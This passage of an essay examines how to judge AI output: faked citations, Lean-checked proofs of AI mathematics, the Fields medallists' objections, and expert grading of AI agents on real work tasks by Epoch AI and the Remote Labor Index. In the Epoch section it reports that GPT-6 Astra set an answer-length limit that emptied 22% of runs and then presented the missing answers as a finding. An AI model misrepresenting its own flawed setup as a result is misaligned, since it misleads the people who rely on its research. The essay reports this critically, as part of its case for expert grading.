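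Citations show that other researchers noticed a paper and perhaps used it, but AI makes them cheaper to fake. Zhang and colleagues' 117 papers cost about $1,050 in total. If they had all cited one another, each would have had 116 citations. A better measure is how many unconnected teams built on the method in their own experiments, though counting them requires reading the citing papers.

For apps, continued use is better evidence than downloads. People may install an app out of curiosity, but if they still open it a month later, that suggests it does something useful. An app that still works after a year of operating system updates also provides some evidence about the quality of its code, which Apple's reviewers never see. But developers can inflate use with constant notifications, and revenue with subscriptions that are hard to cancel. Continued use also underrates some good apps because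 people need them only once a year.

Repeat listening provides the same kind of evidence for music, if the listener chose to hear the song again. But bots can easily fake repeat plays. The best measure would be the number of established listeners who searched for the song, or played it from their own library, a month after first hearing it. Only the streaming services have that data.

### When the result can be checked directly

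In mathematics, a computer can sometimes check a result before any gatekeeper sees it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting solutions or progress on 372 problems. The next day, it withdrew three because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. About 45% of the manuscripts came with computer-checkable proofs, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Those proofs showed what the model could do before any journal had made a decision.

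Lean is a language for writing proofs in complete detail. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones, and its result isn't affected by fatigue or a confident tone. A sign error in the reasoning would make the check fail.

noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains what the kernel doesn't cover. A file can assume something as an extra axiom instead of proving it, although a simple command lists the axioms that a theorem uses. A placeholder called "sorry" lets an unproved step through, along with everything built on it. Some shortcuts hand part of the checking to other software. And a person still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the conjecture named in the title. If someone defines a "good" number in such a way that no number qualifies, Lean will accept a proof of almost anything about good numbers.

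Experts are still needed for that last check. In November, physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version of an AI-made proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. The company had not yet released the 1,147-page written proof (Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*). Experts chosen by the developer are less independent than a journal's referees, but these physicists had a much narrower job because the computer had already checked the reasoning.

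A reliable checker also nearly removes the problem of repeated attempts. Under ordinary peer review, reviewers will probably accept at least one of ten substandard papers. If a proof checker accepted one bad proof in a million (an invented figure), it would have only a 0.1% chance of accepting any of a thousand bad proofs. So a proof that passes is almost certainly right, even after many failed attempts.

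The failures still matter for judging how reliable the model is. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. That is a very strong record for open research problems, and knowing how many were attempted makes it far more informative than a list of successes. People need to check the manuscripts that lack computer-checkable proofs, and the three withdrawals in one day give only a minimum for the number of errors among them.

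Laboratory experiments can provide a similar check. OpenAI reported that 35 of 322 lab-made proteins designed with GPT-6.2 bound to their targets, or about 11% (Linford (2026), in *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*). How well anyone describes a protein doesn't affect whether it binds, and the reported rate includes the 287 failures. However, binding is only an early step towards a useful drug, so this too is a proxy.

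Many mathematicians make the same complaint about solved problems. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration against AI companies' use of open problems as a benchmark. They don't dispute that AI now solves important problems. Their central point, quoted in Cornelißen's *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen* (2026), is that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. More than 7,000 people had signed the declaration within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026).

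*25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (第一财经, 2026) summarises the Fields medallists' argument that famous problems served as landmarks because whoever solved one had usually found a new idea. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified that idea until students could learn it. A company competing to settle as many problems as possible may produce many true-or-false verdicts without that process. The medallists also object that companies have announced some solutions too hastily to explain the new ideas or credit earlier work.

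Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that the objections "will not age well". He thinks standards of proof and understanding have always changed, and that the classification of finite simple groups, which humans proved over thousands of pages, is already more than one person can fully absorb. He expects many mathematicians may have to work together to interpret what AI produces.

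Nguyen may well be right that people can come to understand these proofs, but that wouldn't make the number of solved problems a good measure of understanding. Solving a famous problem was good evidence of insight in people because few could do it without insight, and nobody has shown that the same is true of AI. Later work would be better evidence, for example if other mathematicians used a method from an AI proof on a different problem. The medallists' objection doesn't undermine the narrower claim that a model can prove hard theorems, whether or not its proofs help anybody understand mathematics.

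### Grading by people who know the job

Most work has no equivalent of Lean. The next best option is to give a system real tasks and have people who know the job grade every result. The research group Epoch AI has done this with its own work, and FrontierCode is meant to approximate it for code.

In the first round, published in October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and research design. Each model got roughly the information a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt per task and no human help (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The results therefore don't depend on human filtering or repeated attempts.

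In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders used the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. A score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye stress that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of that work if a person had submitted it.

In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' answers that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. A reviewer could easily mistake this for a real result in a well-written paper, while a colleague who knows how to run such experiments is more likely to suspect the setup.

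Epoch published a second set of results in November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. A venue that only accepts or rejects would have turned down both models' work without revealing the 17-point difference. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, so developers can't yet rely on them to choose what to submit.

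The finding that no model met the standard on any task is weaker evidence of AI's limits than it sounds. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the collection because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks that models master, AI will always look incapable on the ones that remain. Eleven tasks at one organisation are also a small sample, and employees may be strict about work that could replace their own.

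The Remote Labor Index is broader, with 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth about $144,000 in total (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs at pro*). Judges compare each result with a paid professional's work on the same project, a matched human comparison that most acceptances lack. The best agent's success rate rose from 2.5% at the index's October 2025 launch to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 the following summer, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Press reports gave 16.1% because the agent had then attempted only 218 of the projects. Part of the increase came from better software around the model, including a second agent that checked the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction.

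Success rates are much higher when the standard is lower. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) collected more than 17,000 evaluations from workers in the relevant jobs, covering over 3,000 text-based tasks. They project that by 2029 most models will complete 80% to 95% of such tasks at a "minimally sufficient" level, according to Fortune's *MIT finds AI mostly produces minimally sufficient work* (2026). This is consistent with the 15.8%, since a passable email is much easier to produce than an architectural model a client would pay for.

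Direct grading also has limits, even when experts do the grading and the developer reports every attempt. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in the Remote Labor Index and similar tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score would not show that AI can do the whole job. A freelancer also has to find the client and work out what the client wants.
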